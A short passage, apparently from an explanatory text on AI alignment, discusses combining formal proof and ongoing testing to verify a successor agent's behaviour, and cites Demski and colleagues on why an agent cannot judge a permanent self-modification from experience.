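A builder can therefore combine proof and testing, for example by proving that the successor's code never issues the instruction to open the valve, and then testing how the successor behaves towards the people who could open it. Testing must continue after the successor starts work, because it may meet situations that the earlier tests didn't cover. However, Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.
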